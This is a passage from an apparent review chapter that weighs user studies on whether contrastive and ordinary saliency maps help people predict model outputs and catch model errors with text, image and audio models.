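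## Do contrastive explanations help people predict a model? Tests with text and images

The audio experiments described so far don't isolate the effect of contrast on readers, because none of them gave one group of people an ordinary saliency map and another group a contrastive map of the same output. Researchers have made that comparison with text and images, usually measuring simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's output.

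*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and the explanation, and predicts what the model will do when the input changes. Forward simulation is easier to run, but it is also easier to pass for the wrong reason, because the explanation may give away the answer. For example, an explanation that only stated the output would let people predict it perfectly without telling them why the model produced it.

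### Which word did the model prefer?

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, studied GPT-2, which predicts the next word of a text. Given "Can you stop the dog from", it predicted "barking". Ordinary maps tend to give the highest score to the last word before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which is followed by a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would fit just as well. With "crying" as the foil, the contrastive map highlighted "dog", and with "walking" it highlighted "stop".

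They adapted three methods to take account of a foil and tested two of them on people. Erasure is feature ablation applied to one word at a time. Gradient × input multiplies each word's gradient by the numbers that represent the word inside the network. The contrastive version of each method subtracts the foil's score from the target's, as the difference score in speech translation does.

Ten graduate students in machine learning took part in the user study. Each worked through ten pairs of easily confused words, such as "herself" and "himself" or "summer" and "winter", with 40 sentences in a row for each pair. They saw the text before the missing word, the two candidates and, except in the control condition, a map. They chose the word they thought GPT-2 had preferred and said whether the map had been useful. GPT-2 was right in exactly half of the sentences, so a student who always picked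 the correct word would have scored 50 per cent.

| Explanation | Predicted correctly, all sentences | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Map rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
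| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrast raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points with gradient × input and by 1.5 with erasure. The percentages are consistent with 800 answers per condition, so these gains would be 13 and 12 extra correct answers. Two sets of 800 answers would often differ by two points by chance alone. Yin and Neubig therefore used a linear mixed-effects model, which allows for some students being better at the task and some word pairs being harder. They estimated the effect at 1.5 points with a p-value of 0.050, exactly their threshold for significance.

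The source of the gain also differs between the table and the statistical model. In the table, the contrast helped mainly when GPT-2 was wrong. In the statistical model, it raised accuracy by 2.6 points when GPT-2 was right and lowered it slightly, though not significantly, when GPT-2 was wrong. Adjusting for students and word pairs can change an estimate, but this reversal is a reason not to rely much on either pattern. The study is best read as weak evidence for a small benefit.

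Contrastive maps affected people's opinions more than their accuracy. With erasure, students rated 65 per cent of the contrastive maps useful, compared with 47 per cent of the ordinary ones, although their accuracy hardly differed between the two. Their ratings were related to their accuracy. With contrastive erasure, they predicted correctly 71 per cent of the time when they found the map useful and 54 per cent when they did not. But some sentences are easier than others, and an easy sentence may make its map look useful.

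### How a map can give away the answer

Yin and Neubig let people see the saliency maps while predicting the model's output, because they wanted to know whether a map helped with the sentence at hand. Other researchers had recommended hiding some kinds of explanation at this stage because they can reveal the output, but Yin and Neubig argue that a saliency map cannot easily do this.

Accuracy was about 65 per cent, so the maps did not make the answer obvious, but a contrastive map does contain a clue that an ordinary one lacks. Swapping target and foil would reverse the sign of every score, so words that had counted in favour would count against. A student who sees that "dog" counts in favour of GPT-2's choice and knows that dogs bark can work out that the choice was "barking" rather than "crying". This is a sensible use of the map, but it requires no understanding that would help with the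 next sentence. Some of the 1.5 points may come from this clue.

To guard against leaks, *ConSim* (2025) has participants first study examples with the model's predictions and, in some conditions, explanations. They then receive new examples without the predictions and say what the model would have answered. In most of its experiments the participants are language models, which are cheaper than people. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used this way can answer without relying on the explanations. RexNet's listeners could do the same by recognising the emotion for themselves.

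### Matching heatmaps to labels

The largest reported benefit of contrast comes from images. In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) explain every label that a classifier gives substantial probability, not only the most probable one. They first identify the labels the classifier confuses by recording which ones tend to appear together among its top answers. For a picture of a cello and a guitar, this puts "cello" and "violin" in one group and three plucked instruments in another.

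The method then contrasts the groups to find the region that each group refers to. Next, it contrasts the labels within a group by subtracting one map from the other and setting negative values to zero. In the example, the broad bottom of the instrument supports "cello" over "violin", and the middle of the strings supports "violin" over "cello".

The user study included 60 postgraduates who had trained image networks and 60 first-year undergraduates who had not. Each participant saw a picture, two labels that the classifier confuses and a heatmap for each label. They had to match the labels to the heatmaps. In the training phase they saw the right answer after each guess, and in the test phase they matched new examples. Xie and colleagues told them to rely on what they had learned about the heatmaps rather than on their own idea of what an object, such as a cello, looks like.

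Each person saw maps from one of three methods. One made an ordinary map for each label separately. Another multiplied the map for a label by the inverse of the map for its rivals, much as Zhang and Lim's discount formula does. The third was the two-stage method. The last two columns show confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Maps | Correct, postgraduates | Correct, undergraduates | Confidence, postgraduates | Confidence, undergraduates |
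|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Multiplied by the inverse | 57% | 51% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Two-stage | 83% | 75% | 3.6 | 3.4 |

A gain of 35 to 38 points over ordinary maps is far too large to be due to chance, even with about 20 people per cell. Xie and colleagues describe the task as forward simulation, but participants had to tell two maps apart, not predict which label the classifier would rank first. Ordinary maps for "cello" and "violin" are often almost identical, and Xie and colleagues call matching such maps virtually impossible, so participants were bound to do badly with them.

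A useless method could pass this test. Suppose it always marked the top left corner of a picture for "cello" and the bottom right corner for "violin". After a few rounds of training with feedback, everyone would match the maps perfectly without knowing anything about the classifier. The scores for ordinary maps are also odd, because both groups did slightly but significantly worse than the 50 per cent expected from random matching. Something in those maps, or in the choice of pictures, may have led people towards the wrong label.

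A deletion test on 10,000 images independently supports the two-stage maps. Removing the pixels they marked for a label lowered that label's probability and raised those of competing labels more efficiently than removing the pixels marked by the other methods. The multiplied maps are more troubling because they did worse than ordinary maps on one of the test's two measures (0.070 against 0.082, where higher is better). Yet people matched them more accurately and with more confidence, so maps can evidently become easier to tell apart without becoming more faithful to the contrast.

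### When the contrast changes little

The case for contrastive maps rests partly on the claim, made in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), that humans intuitively produce and interpret explanations contrastively. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues tested the part about producing explanations in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023). They asked people to mark the words in 100 short biographies that showed why someone was, for example, a nurse, and the words that showed why the person was a nurse rather than a physician.

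The contrastive question led people to mark about four words instead of eight. In a surgeon's biography, they left out "medical degree", which fits a physician equally well. But the two sets of answers overlapped a lot. People who answered different questions agreed about as much as people who answered the same one.

Eberle and colleagues then compared these words with ordinary and contrastive maps from three families of language model. Neither kind of map was clearly closer to the human choices. Over all the biographies, the two kinds' agreement with those choices differed in most cases by no more than 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The main reason is that the maps were so similar. For RoBERTa, a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels, the two kinds correlated at 0.88 to 0.93 on the biographies, which had five possible occupations, and at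 0.97 to 0.99 on articles about eight classes of animal. On film reviews that were either positive or negative, they marked practically the same words, as expected when there is only one possible foil.

The correlations were lowest, between 0.38 and 0.79, for T5, which writes its answer as text and so chooses from a whole vocabulary. This helps reconcile the result with the "barking" example. A model that chooses among tens of thousands of words needs a lot of evidence to settle on the right kind of word, and a contrast removes that shared evidence from the map. A classifier with five labels may have little shared evidence to remove. The labels were also easy to separate, and Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that a dentist and a psychologist are very different professions. The two kinds of map differed more when the model was unsure of its answer, which is when a reader has most reason to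 ask about the alternative.

The distance between the decisive word and the prediction matters too. Yin and Neubig tested their maps on sentences in which grammar determines the right word, such as "Katherine can't help herself". With gradient × input, an average of 1.4 other words ranked ahead of the decisive one in ordinary maps and 0.5 in contrastive maps. But contrastive maps did much worse than ordinary ones on phrases like "this mouse", where the decisive word comes immediately before the prediction. Ordinary maps tend to mark the last word, which is correct in these phrases.

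Eberle and colleagues did not show the maps to readers, so their study does not contradict the user studies. But it weakens the argument that contrastive maps must help because people think contrastively.

### Recent studies with written explanations

Two newer experiments tested contrastive explanations in words. Buçinca and colleagues asked 628 people to choose the best exercise for fictional characters. Some saw an AI's suggestion with a one-sided justification, and others saw it contrasted with the exercise most people would have picked (the foil). On later questions without help, the contrastive group chose correctly 47 per cent of the time, the one-sided group 39 per cent, and people who had never had an AI 32 per cent. A group shown a randomly chosen foil scored 41 per cent, which suggests that the choice of foil matters, although the difference between the two contrastive groups was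 only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

These people had learned about exercise, not about the AI. While the AI was advising them, the contrastive explanations made no significant difference to their accuracy, and both groups accepted 58 per cent of its wrong suggestions. People can learn about a subject from an explanation without getting better at noticing when the model is wrong.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, described the actions of a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone to 104 people. Those who read contrastive explanations trusted the machines more than those who read full ones. Their median trust ratings, out of 5, were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. People who got no explanation gave median ratings of 3.33 and 3.5, not significantly different from either group. Contrastive explanations may therefore have helped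 by avoiding the drawbacks of long ones.

In one scenario, a badly chosen foil led most people to prefer the full explanation. The contrastive version said why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, and so left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suggests letting users name the foil themselves. Participants rated their own understanding but never had to predict what either machine would do, so the study measures confidence more than simulatability.

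### What readers of sound would lack

The tests with text and images gave people three advantages that listeners rarely have. First, the units, such as the word "dog", mean something by themselves, unlike a tenth of a second of speech. Second, people can take in a sentence or a pair of heatmaps at a glance and look back and forth, while a listener has to play a recording, remember it and play it again. Third, the foil was obvious, because the students and the heatmap matchers always had both candidates in front of them. RexNet's listeners had a comparison emotion but not the prediction.

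A test with speech translation could use the other grammatical gender as the foil. An experimenter could play "I was curious", show the two Italian forms, *curioso* and *curiosa*, and ask which one the model wrote. The Conformer models would suit this test because they get half or fewer of the feminine words right, so people could not reliably infer the answer from hearing a woman's voice. But the contrastive map might not help much. It could be entirely faithful and mark the word "I" whichever form the model wrote. People would then have to tell the forms apart by which frequencies it marked within that word, and few could read that from a spectrogram.

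## Do saliency maps help people catch a model's errors?

People who can predict a model's output may still accept it when it is wrong. An experiment that tests whether maps prevent this needs some wrong outputs, a comparison group without maps, and a count of the errors each group accepts. A limited search found no audio experiment with all three. The listeners in Zhang and Lim's study and the medical students in Lim and colleagues' study worked only with cases the model had got right. Li and colleagues told their raters in advance that every clip was fake, so the raters could not catch a detector calling genuine speech fake. Heritage and colleagues asked listeners to find faults in synthetic speech, not in the network that rated it. According to Buck and colleagues, studies that explain audio models mostly rely on looking at the maps. The evidence on catching errors therefore comes from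 studies with images.

### Counting the results of 68 studies

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies from 52 publications that measured how saliency maps affect people's performance with image models. In the 47 studies that compared maps with no explanation, maps improved performance in 55.3 per cent, made no detectable difference in 70.2 per cent, and worsened it in 29.8 per cent, with some studies reporting more than one of these results.

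These shares add up to 155 per cent because Müller counted each study under every kind of result it contained. If maps helped people when the model was wrong but made no difference when it was right, the study counts under both benefit and null effect. If maps raised accuracy but slowed people down, it counts under both benefit and drawback. The percentages correspond to 26, 33 and 14 studies, or 73 results from 47 studies.

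The counts also give little information about the size of the effects. A gain of one percentage point in a single condition counts as much as a gain of twenty points in every condition. Müller did not pool the effects into an average, and warns against reading too much into the percentages. A study with many conditions also has more chances to appear in all three categories. Only 52.9 per cent of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis, so some of the positive and negative effects may be due to chance, and some of the null effects may come from studies too small to detect a modest gain. In about half of the publications, the user study was added to a paper presenting a new technical method, so the researchers presumably hoped for a good result. Müller searched for studies in February 2024, so the counts leave out later work.

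The results vary by task. Saliency maps have worked best for showing that a model relies on the wrong cue. They have had mixed results in helping people judge whether a single prediction is wrong. When people classify images with a model's help, adding maps mostly brings no improvement.

### Finding out that a model relies on the wrong cue

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow, rather than by the animal. They asked people, before and after showing them the model's maps, whether they trusted it. The maps helped people notice the problem.

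Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated this test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* with a stricter measure, asking people to predict the model's labels instead of whether they trusted it. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the model's label for each and, in most groups, a map. They then predicted the model's labels for seven new pictures, shown without maps so that no map could give away the answer. The model had mislabelled half of the huskies and wolves they saw, so a person who only recognised the animal would have been right half the time.

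Two other groups of participants did the same with different pictures. One group saw leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The other saw kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard image network often confuses, and again the network had mislabelled half of the pictures. Each condition had about 30 people. As a control, some participants saw a decoy map, computed from the picture without using the model. The table gives average accuracy over the three tests, and an asterisk marks a significant improvement over seeing no map.

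| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Decoy | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

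With the huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points. Its smooth blobs are good for showing that a network is using the background. With the leaves, where people had to learn what a successful model was doing, the gains were smaller and the plain gradient did about as well as any method. With the foxes, no method helped, and Grad-CAM had the lowest average, although the differences were not significant.

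Colin and colleagues investigated why the fox maps failed to help people. The fox maps did no worse than the others on a deletion test, and across the tasks, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. The fox maps were also no more complicated to look at. The best predictor of failure was how similar the marked regions looked in the two classes. A map can show that a network used the ears, but not whether it was detecting pointed ears or round ones.

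This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only three sets of pictures, which also differed in other ways. The husky model made its mistakes by following one rule, which a person could pick up from a few examples. The fox network may have made its mistakes for many different reasons. If so, no one could have learned to predict them from fifteen pictures, even with a better explanation.

### Noticing a fault and rejecting the model

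Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to imagine they were testing dog-breed classifiers for a company that sells them. Participants saw pictures, the model's labels and one of three kinds of gradient-based map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 when the model worked properly, and 2, 2 and 3 when it relied on the background.

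People therefore had doubts about the background model, and most said that the map did not highlight the part they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected other faulty models much more firmly, including one trained on wrong labels, which got medians of 1, 2 and 1. They based those rejections mainly on the labels, which they could see were wrong, and seldom on the maps. The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show how much the maps contributed to the doubts about the background model.

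A larger study by much the same team, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added such a group. The team recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and warned only some of them that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested TCAV, which scores how much a model depends on concepts the user names, and a method that shows the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

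| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Müller counts this as evidence that maps help, because people with maps were less willing to recommend the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps were ineffective, because a median of 3 means people were undecided. Both readings fit the table. The maps raised doubts but did not lead people to reject the model, even when they knew it might have this kind of fault. Only the warned TCAV group rejected it. The medians are also rough measures, since participants who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model above the sound one.

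The 2022 study also examined the maps without any readers. In one test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, and added a hospital's tag to the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They called a network faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays usually made it switch to the youngest group. They compared each network's maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity scale where identical pictures score 1 and unrelated pictures score close to 0. Maps from the faulty network scored 0.65 to 0.81, while maps of the same tagged X-rays from a network that ignored the tag scored 0.46 to 0.61.

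So the maps tended to highlight the tag whether or not the network used it, and a person who saw this could easily mistake a good model for a faulty one. Müller describes a similar imbalance in another experiment, where maps helped people recognise that a model relied on an irrelevant feature but helped less when it did not.

Adebayo and colleagues also tried a blurred background as the irrelevant signal, and every method struggled to reveal it. Even a visible signal such as the tag shows up only if someone maps an image that contains it, for the label it goes with. The researchers advise using maps to confirm an existing suspicion. That is a more limited use than finding an unknown fault, but it would still have shown that the wolf classifier relied on snow once someone suspected it.

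### Judging a single prediction

In everyday use, people usually see one prediction and have to decide whether to believe it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 50 people for each method and task. It used pictures of 200 bird species with the names hidden, so participants had to judge by the explanation instead of their knowledge of birds.

When participants used Grad-CAM maps to judge a model's predictions about birds, they believed 72.4 per cent of the right predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. If half of the predictions were wrong, a person judging at these rates would decide correctly 52.6 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On pictures of everyday objects, participants believed 70.8 per cent of the right predictions and 55.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

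Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. The experiment shows that people were poor at telling right predictions from wrong ones using the maps. It does not show that the maps increased people's trust, because there was no group without maps, and people who see no map might also believe two predictions in three. Kim and colleagues left out such a group because, with the species names hidden, its members would have had nothing to base their judgments on.

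In a second task, participants saw four possible labels for a picture, each with its own map, and tried to pick the correct one. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. With Grad-CAM on the birds, participants picked the correct label 71.2 per cent of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4 per cent when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they could still identify the label it had chosen 53.6 per cent of the time. A method can therefore do fairly well on simulatability, helping people tell which label the model chose, and still be useless for catching its errors.

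Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, asked whether maps help people understand an error they already know about. They showed 150 crowdworkers a picture with its correct label and told them that a computer had mislabelled it. The workers then tried to pick the computer's wrong label from five options, four of them random. Some workers also saw five maps made with three methods.

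In the first experiment, workers chose correctly 73 per cent of the time with maps and 81 per cent without. But the two conditions used different pictures, and most of the workers took part in both. A second, better controlled experiment used the same 200 pictures in both conditions, with separate groups of workers. Accuracy was 63 per cent with maps and 73 per cent without. The loss came almost entirely from 112 pictures in which the model had confused two things that look alike, where accuracy was 66 per cent with maps and 84 per cent without. For pictures in which the model had used only part of an object or had picked out a different object, the maps appeared to help slightly, but the differences were not significant.

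The random options may explain much of this. If a computer mislabels one kind of dog and only one option is another dog, the answer is obvious. A person studying five maps, some of which black out most of the picture, may miss that clue. The groups were also small, with only 42 workers supplying the 1,000 answers with maps. Shen and Huang ran their statistical test across pictures, so a few careless workers could have affected the result more than the p-value suggests. Still, both experiments found effects in the same direction, and neither shows any sign of the expected benefit from maps.

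In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had people decide whether a model's labels were correct. Maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar pictures from the training data. When the task was to distinguish dog breeds, people working with the model and its maps did worse than the model alone. People may make a good model's decisions worse even without maps, so this comparison does not show that the maps caused the drop. But Müller reports that on dog pictures altered to fool the model, the maps themselves lowered people's accuracy, presumably because people who did not know the breeds accepted wrong labels.

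Other studies had better results. Müller found several in which maps helped people predict the model's output or whether it would be right, but only when the model was wrong. Maps seem to help most when the model fails on a familiar picture that people find easy. Most people assume that what is easy for them is easy for the model, and a map can show them that the model was responding to something else.

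Overall accuracy can hide a change in overreliance. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly. Without maps, a person accepts 81 of the 90 right labels and rejects 5 of the 10 wrong ones, making 86 correct decisions. With maps, the person accepts 87 right labels and rejects 3 wrong ones, making 90 correct decisions. Accuracy has risen even though the person now accepts seven of the model's errors instead of five. Where errors are rare but serious, as in medical screening, this change could do more harm than good.

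### Doing the task with the model's help

Saliency maps help people least when they have to classify the pictures themselves. Müller found no convincing evidence that the maps help with everyday objects, which people recognise anyway. The maps did not help much with harder tasks either. In one study, they did not help people estimate ages from photographs of faces, probably because people knew where to look for wrinkles but not how to turn wrinkles into a number of years. Distorting the maps did not change people's accuracy, which suggests that they were not using the maps much.

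Saliency maps rarely helped experts either. They usually failed to improve doctors' readings of medical images. In one study, they helped doctors only when the disease was present, and led them to see disease in normal images. In another, they did not help experts classify mines in sonar images, which are made from echoes.

The exception is when maps are used for training. In two studies, people learning to distinguish similar categories saw maps as feedback after each attempt, and did better in a later test. The maps showed them a distinguishing feature they had not found themselves, and they then had many pictures to practise on. Results were similar for the leaves in Colin and colleagues' experiment.

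Older research on visual inspection gives another reason to expect gains in some jobs. People find a target, such as a suspicious object in a luggage scan, more often when a system marks it correctly, but they miss real targets and report ones that are not there when it marks the wrong place. Müller could not check whether saliency maps bring the same benefit, because the relevant studies compared people who had both the model's predictions and the maps with people who had neither.

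### Why a sensible-looking map reassures people

Suppose a network labels a husky "wolf" and the saliency map highlights the animal's head. The viewer sees that the network used the animal, not the snow, and concludes that it worked properly. But evidence for either label would be in the head, so the map rules out only one kind of mistake, relying on the background, while people take it as proof that the network made no mistake.

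Several of the studies Müller reviews fit this account. People tended to infer that a model was right when its map marked an informative area. In one experiment, well-placed maps led people to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. In another, maps made people agree more with the model's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones, the opposite of what a useful explanation should do.

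*AttributionLab* (2023) warns that researchers can make the same mistake about the maps themselves if they take a highlighted object as proof that the method works.

Reassurance from saliency maps does the most harm when the maps for right and wrong labels look alike. Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of a picture and always chooses the label with the strongest heatmap. Participants could find its choice just by picking the most strongly coloured of four maps. But on the bird pictures they did so only 50.4 per cent of the time when BagNet was right and 30 per cent when it was wrong, apparently because its maps for the leading labels were so similar. The fox pictures and Shen and Huang's look-alike objects posed much the same problem.

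None of these image experiments tested a contrastive map with a named foil. Such a map ought to help by making the model's choice easier to see, but the viewer would still need to judge whether the choice was right. If the map marked a fox's ears as the reason for "kit fox" rather than "red fox", a person who did not know how the two species' ears differ would be no better able to catch an error.

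People like explanations even when the explanations do not help. At the end of their experiments, Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. On average, they wanted it 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. Participants also rated their understanding of the explanations as fair to good, but lowered the rating once they saw their scores.

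### The case for the maps

In the interviews Müller reviews, developers who use saliency maps at work said the maps helped them think of features a model might be using, notice when it attended to something unreasonable, and work out why it failed on new data. A developer can look at hundreds of maps, form a hypothesis, alter some images to test it, and retrain the model. Very few of the experiments let people do anything like this. At least 62 per cent of the studies in the review recruited laypeople. Kim and colleagues' participants spent about seven minutes on the Grad-CAM tests, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is far from how people would use explanations in practice.

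Müller defends the maps mainly by arguing that many experiments required information the maps do not contain. The maps show where a model's evidence is. This is enough when the fault has a location, such as a background or a tag, but not when two classes differ in the shape of the same part. On this view, the fox result is not a failure of the maps. The defence is fair, but it limits what anyone can claim for the maps, because a person checking a prediction does not know in advance which kind of error to expect.

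*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also argues that *HIVE* asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague ideas, which differ a lot from person to person, and hid numbers that the models use to reach their decisions. These objections mainly concern models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. They explain much less about the Grad-CAM results, in which people only said whether they believed a prediction.

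Developers can be misled too. According to Müller, some stopped looking for further faults after finding an apparent problem in a few examples, without checking whether it affected the rest of the data. They also did not always know what to do about a fault they had found. *AttributionLab* argues that human inspection of maps is flawed by confirmation bias but still useful for debugging.

Adding information about what the model detected seems to help. Müller found studies that combined maps with concepts or with similar example pictures, and in all of them the combination was more useful than the map alone. Müller cautions that researchers often design such comparisons to show off the new method.

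### What carries over to sound

The difference between "where" and "what" probably matters more for sound than for images. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* notes that a highlighted speech sound may get its score from a correlated feature, such as its length or pitch movement. Maps for "angry" and "happy" will both mostly mark the voice, much as maps for both foxes may mark the ears, so they will look sensible whether the label is right or wrong.

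Maps should be more useful for finding a wrong cue at a particular moment, such as a beep that the recording software adds to every clip from one hospital. A developer could play the marked moment and recognise the beep. The steady hum in the earlier example of angry clips is more like the blurred background, and a developer would probably miss it unless they already suspected it and compared clips with and without it.

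Even when a clip has an audible fault, a map may highlight a different part of it. Heritage and colleagues checked whether the moment their network's map scored highest was among the half of moments that listeners had highlighted most. It was in 60 to 73 per cent of clips, depending on the method, compared with about half expected by chance. A person who checked the network's rating by listening to the highest-scoring moment would often find little wrong there.

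The image experiments may be a poor guide in another respect. Most people can see that a picture shows a dog, so they can check the model's answer against their own. With sound, whether they can do this depends on the task. Listeners are fairly good at hearing emotion, although they may still copy a label they can see, as some did in RexNet's pilot study. They are much worse than software at recognising fake speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who listened to recordings online without any maps. Listeners were right 68.7 per cent of the time and a detector 94.5 per cent.

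These figures show how hard it would be for a map to help. There are only two possible answers, so when the listener and the detector disagree, one of them is right. If their errors were unrelated, the detector would be right in about 89 per cent of disagreements. Even if listeners were right every time the detector was wrong, the detector would still be right in 85 per cent of disagreements, because listeners make many more mistakes. To improve on the detector's decisions, people using a map would have to overrule it very rarely, and nearly always when it was wrong. Müller and Choong note that detectors often do badly on kinds of fake speech that are new to them, so listeners would be right in a larger share of those disagreements.

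Listeners have also become more suspicious. They correctly accepted only 64.1 per cent of genuine recordings in 2026, down from 72.7 per cent in a similar study in 2021, while their accuracy on fakes hardly changed. With images, the usual worry is that a map makes people too ready to believe a model. If a detector wrongly called a genuine recording fake, a map would give a suspicious listener a particular breath or consonant to distrust, and most people who listen closely for signs of fakery there will probably hear some.
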